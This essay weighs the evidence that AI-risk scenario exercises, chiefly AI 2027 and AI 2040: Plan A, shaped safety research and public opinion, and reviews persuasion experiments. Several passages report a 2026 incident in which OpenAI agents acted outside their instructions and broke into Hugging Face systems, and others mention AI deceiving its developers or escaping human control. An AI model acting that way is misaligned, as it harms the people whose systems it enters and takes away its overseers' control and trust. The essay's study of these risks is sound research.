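An exercise that makes people worse at estimating probabilities can still be worth running if it helps safety researchers notice a problem they would otherwise have missed. Organisers often report that their exercises have done something like this. Their evidence ranges from one sentence in an announcement to a funded and staffed project, so it helps to rank the kinds of evidence before looking at the cases.

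### A scale of evidence

From weakest to strongest, the evidence could be any of these:

1. An organiser claims that the exercise led to something. Organisers know the history best, but they also gain most from a flattering version of it.
2. A later work cites the exercise. This proves only that its author had heard of it.
3. A researcher who did not run the exercise testifies that it changed their plans.
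4. Somebody pays for a project that grew out of the exercise, or spends months on it. People are freer with praise than with money or time.
5. Somebody compares what happened with what would have happened anyway, for example by following similar researchers who never took part.

All the other kinds of evidence can be present even when an exercise made no difference, so the comparison matters most. Suppose a foundation is about to fund research on inspecting data centres when a popular scenario recommends exactly that. The researchers cite the scenario and thank its authors, but the foundation would have funded their work anyway.

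The Future of Life Institute's best-known claim of influence has very weak support. When it launched its 2022 worldbuilding contest, the institute wrote that several of its ongoing policy initiatives "were born" at a worldbuilding summit in 2019. It did not name the initiatives, so outsiders cannot check whether they began at the summit or whether staff had already discussed them for months and participants happened to like them. The institute could easily settle the matter by naming one initiative, publishing the earliest document about it, and asking someone who was there how the idea came up.

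The 2022 contest would have changed safety work if a grant, paper or policy existed whose authors said they took the idea from an entry. The podcast series about the winning worlds and the online course with the Foresight Institute only publicise or teach worldbuilding. Mako Yass's proposal that researchers should demonstrate the danger of AI safely comes closer because it gives researchers something to do, and it would count as uptake if somebody tried it. FLI also ran a forecasting workshop on AI risk and policy with about 20 participants, described in Metaculus and FLI's *AI risk and policy forecasts*. Contest entrants had dealt with some of the same questions, but two projects by one organisation can share a subject without either having led to the other.

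### From a blog post to AI 2027

The best-documented line of influence starts with Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post about how AI would develop over the next five years. Scott Alexander, who later helped to write AI 2027, thought it had held up remarkably well. He also listed some mistakes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. He underestimated the speed of the first two developments and overestimated the threat of the third, which is better than erring in the same direction each time.

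According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, and his work there included scenario planning. This is a fairly strong sign of influence, because a company paid him to do more of what he had done in the post. But the account comes from a friend and collaborator of his, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to hire him. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

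The sequel, AI 2027, came out in April 2025. It describes month by month how companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence in 2027, with two alternative endings. It drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants, and hundreds of people reviewed the text, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the team had accepted a less probable story because a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue about.

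The scenario reached many researchers before publication. Its acknowledgements list Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and dozens of others who work on AI safety. The list also includes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, so being on it does not imply endorsement. It also does not mean that a reviewer changed their plans.

At least one reviewer of AI 2027 went on to work with the AI Futures Project. The project thanked the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for his review, and *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists him as one of six authors on the project's next big scenario. That work took a meaningful amount of his time, though he might well have spent it on similar questions anyway.

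*AI 2027* also tried to get other people to write, offering $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for an argument that substantially changed an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It named three past scenarios that would have met its standard, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, but the bounty did not produce these. David Abecassis, who contributed ideas to *AI 2027* early on, did write an alternative branch of the story.

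Other scenario writers used AI 2027 as well. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cites it in the account of how it built its own scenarios, and says it gathered informal feedback from existing projects such as AI 2027. The British government's scenarios show why a comparison is still necessary. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), came out after AI 2027 but used the same method as the office's previous set in 2023, so GO-Science clearly didn't need AI 2027 to start writing scenarios.

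### How accurate has AI 2027 been?

A researcher who chooses projects because of a scenario has reason to care whether its early predictions came true. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) concludes that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 had described.

AI 2027 places the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, the period would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down, so their adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

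The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, which gave a range of 58 to 66%, because they consider computing power a less central sign of progress. Their choice of the less flattering method counts in their favour.

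The individual results vary a lot:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

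Whether AI 2027 predicted progress in coding accurately depends on which version of its forecast is used. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 104% of the pace expected from a typical AI 2027-speed run of the scenario's own forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace shown in the graph originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the incorrect graph, so the 66% figure is the fairer grade for the public forecast.

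The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment under an assessment in the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of AI 2027's authors explained that the score was low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how large the effect already was in early 2025. The score is therefore a weaker measure of the speed of change than it seems. The author added that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading.

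The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but they admitted that some were easy. For example, their description of how companies train and instruct a model was already accurate when they published it. The error about the leader's head start matters more for safety, because a company six months ahead of its rivals can stop to investigate a worrying model, while a company with no lead will be reluctant to stop.

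The part of AI 2027 that safety researchers care about most has hardly been graded. A commenter on a later copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The forecasters can compare test scores and revenue with their predictions, but those results provide little evidence about whether an AI in 2027 would deceive its developers. Accurate revenue predictions only weakly support the rest of the scenario.

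Some critics responded with forecasts of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) argued that AI 2027 was far off the mark, and predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. The first prediction already looks doubtful, because in July 2026 about a thousand of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second has more than a year to run. Forecasts like these are more useful than complaints that a scenario is far-fetched, because in 2028 anyone will be able to compare both sets of predictions with what happened.

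The grading gave the authors a new forecasting method, which is perhaps AI 2027's clearest contribution to research so far. They write a detailed scenario, measure how quickly real events are following it, and then lengthen or shorten the rest of the timeline to match. A vague scenario would not allow this. But the method assumes that events will follow the scenario at a different speed, so it will mislead anyone who uses it after events have diverged from the scenario.

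### Testing a policy by writing its story

After AI 2027, the AI Futures Project turned from forecasting to recommendations, a change that Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo explained in the project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Scenario scrutiny means taking a policy, trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and seeing where this becomes difficult. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every government and company is acting in its own best interests.

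Turner and Kokotajlo describe several weaknesses that these exercises can expose. Someone who calls for "democratic" AI development may discover they have no idea what it would involve. Someone who wants to retrain workers after AI takes their jobs has to name jobs the AI can't also do. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to say what America does in the year before China catches up.

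Their best example comes from their own draft, in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI that writes code better than any person. When they reached the signing ceremony, the authors asked what would happen next. Each government would gain by carrying on in secret and would suspect the other of planning to, so the agreement was unlikely to last unless each could check what was happening in the other's data centres. The authors realised that much of the technology needed for this did not exist, so they went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID vaccines.

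Arms treaty negotiators have worried about verification for decades. The story was more useful for working out when work on verification has to start, which a list of recommendations could easily have put after the treaty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that the verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. If a president might want such a deal in early 2028, somebody has to begin in 2026 or, at the latest, early 2027.

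Another of their examples is less convincing. They ask what legal liability for AI companies would achieve in the world of AI 2027, where the leading company has an AI it doesn't trust and a Chinese rival two months behind. The company must either risk losing control or give up its lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect its decision. Turner and Kokotajlo concede that liability may look better to someone who fears misuse, because courts would still exist afterwards to make the company pay.

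A case somewhere in between has since occurred. AI agents acted outside their instructions at Hugging Face, but the damage was limited, and OpenAI survived and could be sued. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group sued the company on 29 September 2026, asking a Californian court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The next day Senator Josh Hawley argued at a hearing that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. A writer who tests a policy only against the worst scenario will reject measures that would help in milder ones, which may come first.

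The method also assumes that people act in their own interests. A reader objected that some leaders act out of ego or on a whim, and thought a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy more than any calculation about the race. Turner and Kokotajlo allow for irrational actors as long as the writer explains their behavior. This is a fair answer, but it lets the writer make a leader irrational just when the plan would otherwise fail.

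Turner and Kokotajlo also concede that writing stories has drawbacks. A busy official can take in a list of principles much faster than a story, and readers may waste time arguing about details that don't matter. They recommend writing several stories with different starting conditions, because writers can also grow overconfident or too attached to one future. They compare a story to the blueprint in a building firm's bid. It is reasonable to turn away a firm that can't produce a blueprint, though having one isn't enough reason to hire it.

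Scenario planning, the older method, compares strategies across several futures instead of testing one plan in depth. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for it on the grounds that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting produces reliable predictions. Scenario planning is a core part of the AI Clarity programme at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, so some safety researchers now work on scenarios directly. GO-Science deliberately left any action by the British government out of its five scenarios. Unlike a story written around a policy, each scenario therefore gives officials a baseline to which they can add a policy and see what changes.

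### What became of the planned scenario

The project published the recommended policy in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its staff had spent most of their time on it for the previous year (AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*), and they call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. More than a dozen supplements explain the details.

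In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gives four principles:

- The two countries ban sudden leaps that come from AI doing AI research, to gain time.
- Companies publish how they train their most advanced models.
- AI spreads to many companies and countries, so that nobody gets far ahead.
- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since signing, for example because the new data centres stand in third countries.

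Plan A puts the chance of something like its scenario happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thought that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The "easy mode" objection to the 2022 worldbuilding contest applies here too. It came from a commenter called kokotajlod, almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, and Plan A largely follows the remedy he proposed. It starts from a world like that of AI 2027, the Americans make only good decisions, and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. Plan A acknowledges that the actions it describes are hard, which the 2022 advice allowed.

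But it is a lot to assume that the United States will act wisely. The news site Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders put aside politics and greed. A reader of the announcement noticed that the plan leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which frightened voters might well demand. Under the rules of scenario scrutiny, this is a serious omission because seizing the companies could serve an American president's interests.

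The plan's details have also been useful in arguments among researchers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason it proposes finishing the work within a decade or two. In the discussion under it, one reader expected researchers to discover a way of building superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case a hidden 1.5% might be enough. The reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to it if the political will appeared.

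Another participant, who had worked on the project for months, preferred what he called Plan A\*. Under Plan A, the world builds many data centres and tries to hold back better methods. Under Plan A\*, governments restrict the chips, and the shortage slows the search for better methods. He thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Others argued for Plan S, a much longer halt that the scenario describes as an alternative, and the authors conceded that it might be better than Plan A. People in the discussion now describe their own positions by how far they are from these plans, which has made their disagreements more specific.

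Kokotajlo has also changed his mind since publication. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. On the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Kevin Frazier asked him about feedback from other specialists, such as Tom Davidson, and why he had already revised his estimate of Plan A's chances.

### Did the scenario change anyone's work?

Verification is the most promising candidate for a research topic that these exercises have influenced. By October 2025, Turner and Kokotajlo had reported that writing out their plan changed their policy priorities, and gave verification as their example. In July 2026, Alexander mentioned in passing that he had recently recommended grants to organisations developing verification technology. Researchers may therefore be paid to fill a gap that writing a scenario exposed.

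There are reasons to doubt each link. The testimony comes from the people who invented the method, and Alexander contributed to Plan A. He recommended grants to organisations that were already working on verification, and he did not say that the scenario was his reason. Others want the same research for different reasons. Fist, Khan and colleagues also call for faster work on verification in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but they started from an open letter by employees of AI companies. The scenario may have brought some grants forward, but verification would have had supporters without it.

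Researchers have also taken up the plan's transparency rule. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses the rule on its own and calls the underlying arms-control deal an old and simple idea. Plan A mostly contributes the details, which can be very valuable because an old idea may go unused for years when nobody has worked out how to carry it out.

Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 is weak evidence that the scenarios influenced policy. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he asks for more transparency, and for AI companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. Both ideas resemble parts of his team's proposals, but he mentioned neither scenario in his five-minute speech, and as Liu describes it, the Hugging Face breach dominated the hearing. Without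 AI 2027, the senators might have invited someone else, but they would presumably still have held the hearing.

Many people have written stories about AI, and the AI Futures Project is the most famous case because its stories succeeded. A reader who looks only at that case will overestimate what a typical scenario achieves.

### Do contests and hackathons have a comparable case?

The table places the main cases on the scale. None of them comes with a comparison to what would have happened anyway.

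| Exercise | Strongest evidence of influence on research or policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's 2019 summit | Organiser's claim | Names no initiative |
| Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest | A winner's own proposal to researchers | A proposal is not uptake |
| Foresight Institute's 2024 hackathon | Organiser's claim that three proposals were in incubation | The one active group existed beforehand |
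| Apart Research's sprints | Funded project: £60,000 in grants to one team | Teams did ordinary research and did not imagine futures |
| Intelligence Rising | Facilitators' testimony about their own views | They also designed the game |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | OpenAI hired its author | A collaborator tells the story |
| AI 2027 | A reviewer joined the next project; other scenario writers cited it | He might have done similar work anyway |
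| Plan A | Grants for verification | A contributor recommended them, without naming the plan as his reason |

Apart Research's sprints come closest to matching the AI Futures Project's record, and in some ways they do better, since they have led to peer-reviewed papers. But a team that tests whether a language model manipulates its users is learning about a real system, so its success doesn't show whether imagining the future helps. Of the contests and hackathons in the table that do ask people to imagine futures, none has evidence as good as that for Kokotajlo's scenarios.

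The most likely reason is persistence. Kokotajlo has been writing, checking and rewriting the same kind of story since 2021, and for part of that time it was his job. He and his colleagues answer critics, correct their own errors and bring reviewers into the next project. Contest entrants, like most hackathon teams, move on, usually before any researcher has read their work. An organiser who wanted similar results could pay the best team for a year and ask it to defend its imagined world against specialists' criticism.

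Following this advice would waste a lot of time if it is wrong. Plan A took most of a small organisation's time for a year, and months of work by staff at Lightcone Infrastructure, which had built the AI 2027 website. Both groups could have spent that time on verification technology itself.

### An experiment that could measure influence

To test whether imagining a future improves research ideas, an organiser could randomly assign teams in a contest to different instructions. Suppose the contest attracts 144 teams, as the one in 2022 did. Every team proposes one research project or institution that would make advanced AI less dangerous, with the same deadline and prizes. Half of the teams only argue for their proposal. The other half first write a story in which it works, starting from background conditions that the organiser sets, and revise the proposal wherever the story fails.

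Every team then hands in a two-page proposal that leaves out the story. An editor puts the proposals into one format and mixes in some that researchers wrote as part of their normal work. Safety researchers rate them all without knowing where they came from. The most useful question is probably whether the raters would spend a month on the idea, since calling it interesting doesn't commit them to anything. At the end, the raters guess which proposals began as stories. If they guess much better than chance, they weren't really blind to the source.

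With 72 teams in each half, the ratings could reveal a fairly large effect. If the proposals' average scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of about two points, the contest would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 points between the halves.

Uptake is harder to measure because it is rare. Suppose other people take up 5% of ordinary proposals, and writing a story doubles this to 10%. The organiser would then expect about four proposals to be taken up in one half and seven in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 430 teams in each half, or six contests of this size, so several organisers would have to use the same instructions and pool their results.

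A single contest should still record uptake after one and two years, to show whether the proposals that raters liked are the ones people use. The organiser should define uptake in advance, for example as a paper, grant or official document that names the proposal. Somebody who doesn't know which teams wrote stories should count these and ask researchers whether they have started, changed or dropped a project because of a proposal. Dropped projects are easy to miss, because researchers rarely publish anything about a plan they abandoned after reading a good objection.

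Prizes complicate the count, because winning draws attention to a proposal regardless of how its authors came up with it. The organiser could publish all the proposals together in random order, pay the winners privately, and announce the ranking only after the first year's count. Some entrants would dislike this, so the organiser should include it in the rules from the start.

A project like Plan A could run an easier test before publication. Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027. If a similar number volunteered to review the next scenario, the authors could send the draft to a random half of them three months before the other half. Just before sending the second batch, they could ask all the volunteers what they planned to work on in the coming year.

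## Do these exercises change how the public understands AI risk?

It is much harder to find out how a scenario affects the public than how it affects researchers, who can respond with a paper or forecast of their own. Most other people see it, if at all, as a film on YouTube or a headline. Organisers of art and film contests especially want to influence these people, but when they describe success, they often fail to distinguish between reach, recall, accurate understanding, and changed opinion or behaviour.

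Suppose a woman watches *Writing Doom*, the prize-winning film about television writers who need a superintelligent villain. She adds to its reach by clicking on it. If she can still describe the plot a month later, she recalls it. She understands it if she can explain why an AI might do great harm without hating anybody, and knows that the plot isn't a forecast. Her opinion has changed if she now supports a law she used to oppose, and her behaviour has changed if she writes to a politician about it.

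In an invented example, a film that gets 100,000 clicks might have 40,000 viewers who finish it, 12,000 who remember its argument after a month, 6,000 who remember it correctly and 600 who change their minds about a policy. The organiser could still truthfully advertise 100,000 views. People can also change their opinions without understanding the film, since someone who misunderstood it may still be frightened enough to sign a petition.

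No AI contest appears to have measured more than how many people it reached, and most of the published numbers don't measure even that. When the Future of Life Institute announced the results of Keep the Future Human to its more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers, it reported the number of submissions and winners and the amount of prize money, but not how many people had played, watched or read the entries. While his film prize was still open, Peter Diamandis told Observer that it had attracted about 1,000 applicants and might get 5,000 or even 10,000, but those are numbers of filmmakers, not viewers. The best evidence on the other outcomes comes from researchers who gave people different material about AI and then asked them questions.

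### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

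Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected participants' ratings.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
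|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

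"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for 69 hypotheses. The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one result, the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, suggested distraction, and it was not replicated in the larger third experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

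This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But extinction could still crowd out other subjects in the news and in legislation, because front-page space and the number of laws a parliament can pass in a year are limited, while a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly. Headlines are also much shorter than films or scenarios, so the experiments can't show how spending an hour on one of those would affect people.

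### Are stories more persuasive than arguments?

Tabi Ward and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. They had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about a risk such as facial recognition errors, deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Some read a story about a single victim, and others read statistics about the same problem. Both raised concern, but the stories raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

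The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was fictional, while the others came from news reports. This is encouraging for scenario writers because it suggests that a vivid future can worry people as much as a real case. However, a poisoning is easy to picture. One reader of the results doubted that they apply to AGI, and thought that describing the danger of AGI too specifically can backfire.

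Ward and colleagues measured concern, not understanding. The story described what a problem was like for one person. Readers of the statistics learned how large the problem was, so they might well have done better if the team had asked how many people each problem affects. Organisers who want people to worry should probably choose a story, but they may need statistics as well if they want people to judge the danger correctly.

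People may respond even more strongly to a story they help to write. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about themselves in a possible future. They tested two futures, neither of them about AI risk. The first experiment, with 1,007 people, used a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to training grants. The second, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted participants' daily lives. Some participants instead read an expert's story, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

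People who spent about six minutes writing felt that the risk was closer to their own lives than people who read the expert's story did. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, which would move someone from the middle of the readers to above about 65% of them.

Opinions about policy changed less reliably. For satellites, writers supported protective measures more than readers did, by 0.54 standard deviations. For science funding, that difference was only 0.16, and the difference between writers and people who had written about something unrelated was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject is less polarising. But between the experiments they also replaced two questions whose answers had hardly changed with seven more sensitive ones, which may explain part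 of the difference. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject.

If the same is true of AI, a worldbuilding contest may affect its entrants more than its audience. Entrants in 2022 spent far longer than six minutes on their worlds. Nobody seems to have asked them the same questions about AI before and after the contest, although an organiser could put a few on the entry form. Each film from a film contest can reach many people, but they only watch it and don't build a world themselves.

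Plain argument can also change minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also had less confidence that testing can make AI safe, but the evidence was weaker, with a ratio of about 37. The results were inconclusive on whether they changed their views on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is surprising given what they had read.

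The finding about safety tests needs some caution, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everybody. If the later questions described tasks that are harder for a tester, confidence would have dropped even without the articles. They could check this using their data from another 718 people, who answered the surveys after reading neutral articles about AI. The published analysis of the frightening articles compares readers' later answers only with their own earlier ones.

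In the rest of their study, Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. They found little or no effect. The content of a text seems to matter more than this aspect of its style, at least over a single session.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports similar effects from a talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5%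 to 56.9%.

People who came to hear about a book with that title were hardly typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not include the assumption about companies. There was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the authors. Still, the changes in estimates differed by how familiar people said they were with the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

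The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that newcomers had heard one well-presented case and didn't yet know its weak points. To test understanding, researchers could ask them to state the argument for the danger and the best reply to it, and have someone grade the answers without knowing who had attended.

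### What film adds

Experiments give only modest support to the idea that film has much more effect than written argument. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large randomised experiments on political information. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it, but video had a much smaller advantage in persuading them. Unless it looks like news, a film about an invented future gains little from the greater believability of video, because viewers know that the events are fictional.

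*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint, gives some reason to doubt that video even stirs stronger feelings than text. It reports an experiment on international relations that compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text, and a long text with pictures. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. A skilled director would presumably do better than an AI-generated video made for a survey, so the result is better evidence about low-budget video than about film in general.

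In an American survey experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), pictures of menacing film robots had an effect only in combination with the text that came with them. People who read that AI would bring social progress supported it more than people who read a warning about opening Pandora's box. This is relevant to the concern that Effct's prize-winning magazine covers could lose their explanatory notes as they spread online. A frightening cover without its notes may have little effect, which would be better than misleading people but would not achieve the contest's aim.

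Advocates of drama can point to *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists it among films that succeeded in making the public care about an issue. Its fame is evidence that it reached many people, but a film about war draws its largest audience when people already fear one. To show that the film changed opinions, a researcher would have to compare viewers with similar people who had not watched it, and question both groups again some months later.

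Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film although they argue that warnings about extinction don't work. They say it was an exception because nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of a superintelligence. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that films about AI should start from something viewers have experienced, such as a chatbot they use every day.

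But the example weakens another of their arguments, that people defend themselves against any reminder of death by dismissing the message. A film about nuclear war is full of such reminders, so if it succeeded anyway, fear of death can't be enough to make a warning fail.

### The reception of AI 2027

AI 2027 aimed to start a broad public conversation, and Scott Alexander rewrote its text in a more engaging style. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, it briefly got media attention. The AI Futures Project has also run its role-play more than 30 times, with players including congressional staffers and journalists, and Daniel Kokotajlo has since testified before a Senate subcommittee. This is evidence of reach, but it doesn't show what readers understood or whether they changed their minds.

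Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the scenario had much effect on the wider public. They argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low in the years after ChatGPT's release, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

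That contrast suggests that real events interest people more than warnings do. It is weak evidence about AI 2027's effect, because a reader worried by the scenario would have no special reason to search for "AI extinction" online. Asking readers directly would be more informative.

Readers may have taken AI 2027 for a prediction. Its title names a year, the story dates events month by month, and its authors call themselves forecasters and offer to bet against people who disagree. But they have also written that April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, which could take events in many directions. Superintelligence, the event readers are most likely to remember, arrives in this later part of the story, which the authors trust least.

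The AI 2027 team has since moved its estimate for those events to mid-2028 or later, so someone who remembers only the title remembers an outdated year. If 2028 begins without a superintelligence, that person may conclude that the whole warning was false, although the team never claimed to know the year. A less memorable title would have avoided this, but fewer people might have read the scenario. The next scenario, AI 2040, has a milder form of the same problem, since its year comes from a plan it recommends rather than a forecast.

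### Should the message be hopeful or frightening?

People who make hopeful scenarios argue that frightening the public without offering a remedy leaves people either fatalistic or opposed to AI altogether. People who make cautionary scenarios reply that the hopeful ones hide a real danger. Both are testable claims about psychology, but researchers have tested only some of them.

The experiments clearly support the claim that frightening material makes people more worried about AI. Hoes and Gilardi found this with headlines, and Ward and colleagues with stories. Readers in Hou and colleagues' study also came to see AI's effect on society as worse, but that doesn't mean they wanted to stop the technology. For example, someone can expect harm from AI and want strict safety tests while still using it at work every day.

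The evidence on fatalism is thin and mixed. Hou and colleagues' readers lost confidence in safety testing, which fits the fatalist belief that nothing can be done. But Kestin and Soares's audience became more willing to act on the danger even as they came to see it as larger. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Agreeing with a statement takes little commitment, and this was an unusual audience, but fatalists would be unlikely to move in that direction.

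In the satellite experiment, people were more willing to oppose cuts to satellite security after writing about an attack. They had an obvious remedy: spending money on protection. This fits the advice to combine a threat with something people can do about it, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test a version without a remedy, so the threat alone might have worked as well.

Diamandis's claim that dark films have made people afraid of AI has little support. Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people more than once and found that reading technology news predicted changes in their support for AI. Watching science fiction was related to such changes only under certain conditions. Even a clear link would not prove that films cause fear, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones.

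No one has shown that cheerful films make viewers less aware of danger, either. Bingaman and colleagues' result makes it plausible that hopeful material increases support for AI, but more support is a mistake only if viewers end up believing something false. A researcher could test this by asking people who have and haven't seen *The Gifted* whether developers today know how to make sure that an AI has good intentions. If viewers say yes more often, the film has misled them.

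Some campaigners think the choice between extinction and utopia is the wrong one. Trippenbach and colleagues, one of whom works at the Centre for Future Generations, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages about AI. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

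The method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them would move people to act. It also measures what people find compelling in a survey, which may differ from what would get them to contact a politician. The ranking also varied with age. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes, so a student contest might do better with that theme than a national campaign would.

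Concern about jobs and children may also fail to build support for measures against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over everyday harms to make politicians take AI more seriously in general. But a parent worried about chatbots might be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence. The survey did not test whether concern about everyday harms carries over to catastrophic ones. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment found some carry-over in the opposite direction, since headlines about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. This effect was weaker in their third experiment.

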